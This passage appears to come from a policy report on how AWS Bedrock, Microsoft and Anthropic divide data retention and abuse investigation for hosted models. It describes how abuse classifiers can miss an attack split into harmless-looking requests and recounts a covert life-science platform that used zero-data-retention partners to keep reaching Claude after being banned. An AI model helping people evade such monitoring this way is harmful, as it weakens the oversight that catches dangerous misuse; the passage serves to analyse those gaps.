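Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. For most OpenAI models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits retention to traffic that a classifier has flagged, which can be kept for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it calls for all traffic to be kept for the same period, although Anthropic's September change allows exceptions for Fable 5.1. Software then checks the stored material for abuse.

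The flagged traffic may be enough to examine an obvious attack. It would be less useful for reconstructing an attack that someone had split into harmless-looking requests, because the classifier might not have flagged most of them.

To use certain models on Bedrock, including Fable 5, customers also have to choose a setting that lets AWS retain data and share it with the developer. A company can forbid this setting throughout its organization and make exceptions only for approved accounts (InfoQ, 2026). This is a sensible precaution for a bank or hospital with confidential data, but it means that a customer's privacy rules partly determine which models it can use and what investigators can see.

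The developers of the covert platform for life scientists exploited such an arrangement, using a zero data retention service to hide what the researchers were asking. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found in May 2026, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. Anthropic needed those partners' help to cut off the remaining access.

Microsoft's framework gives the company that built the model most of the responsibility for catastrophic-risk testing. Responsibility for investigating misuse is less clear. The developer is usually better placed to recognize dangerous requests, while the host can act faster against a stolen key or a false identity. A rule about who stores the data doesn't determine who must read an alert, warn a victim or tell the other company. If a contract doesn't assign those duties, each company may reasonably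 assume that the other is handling them.
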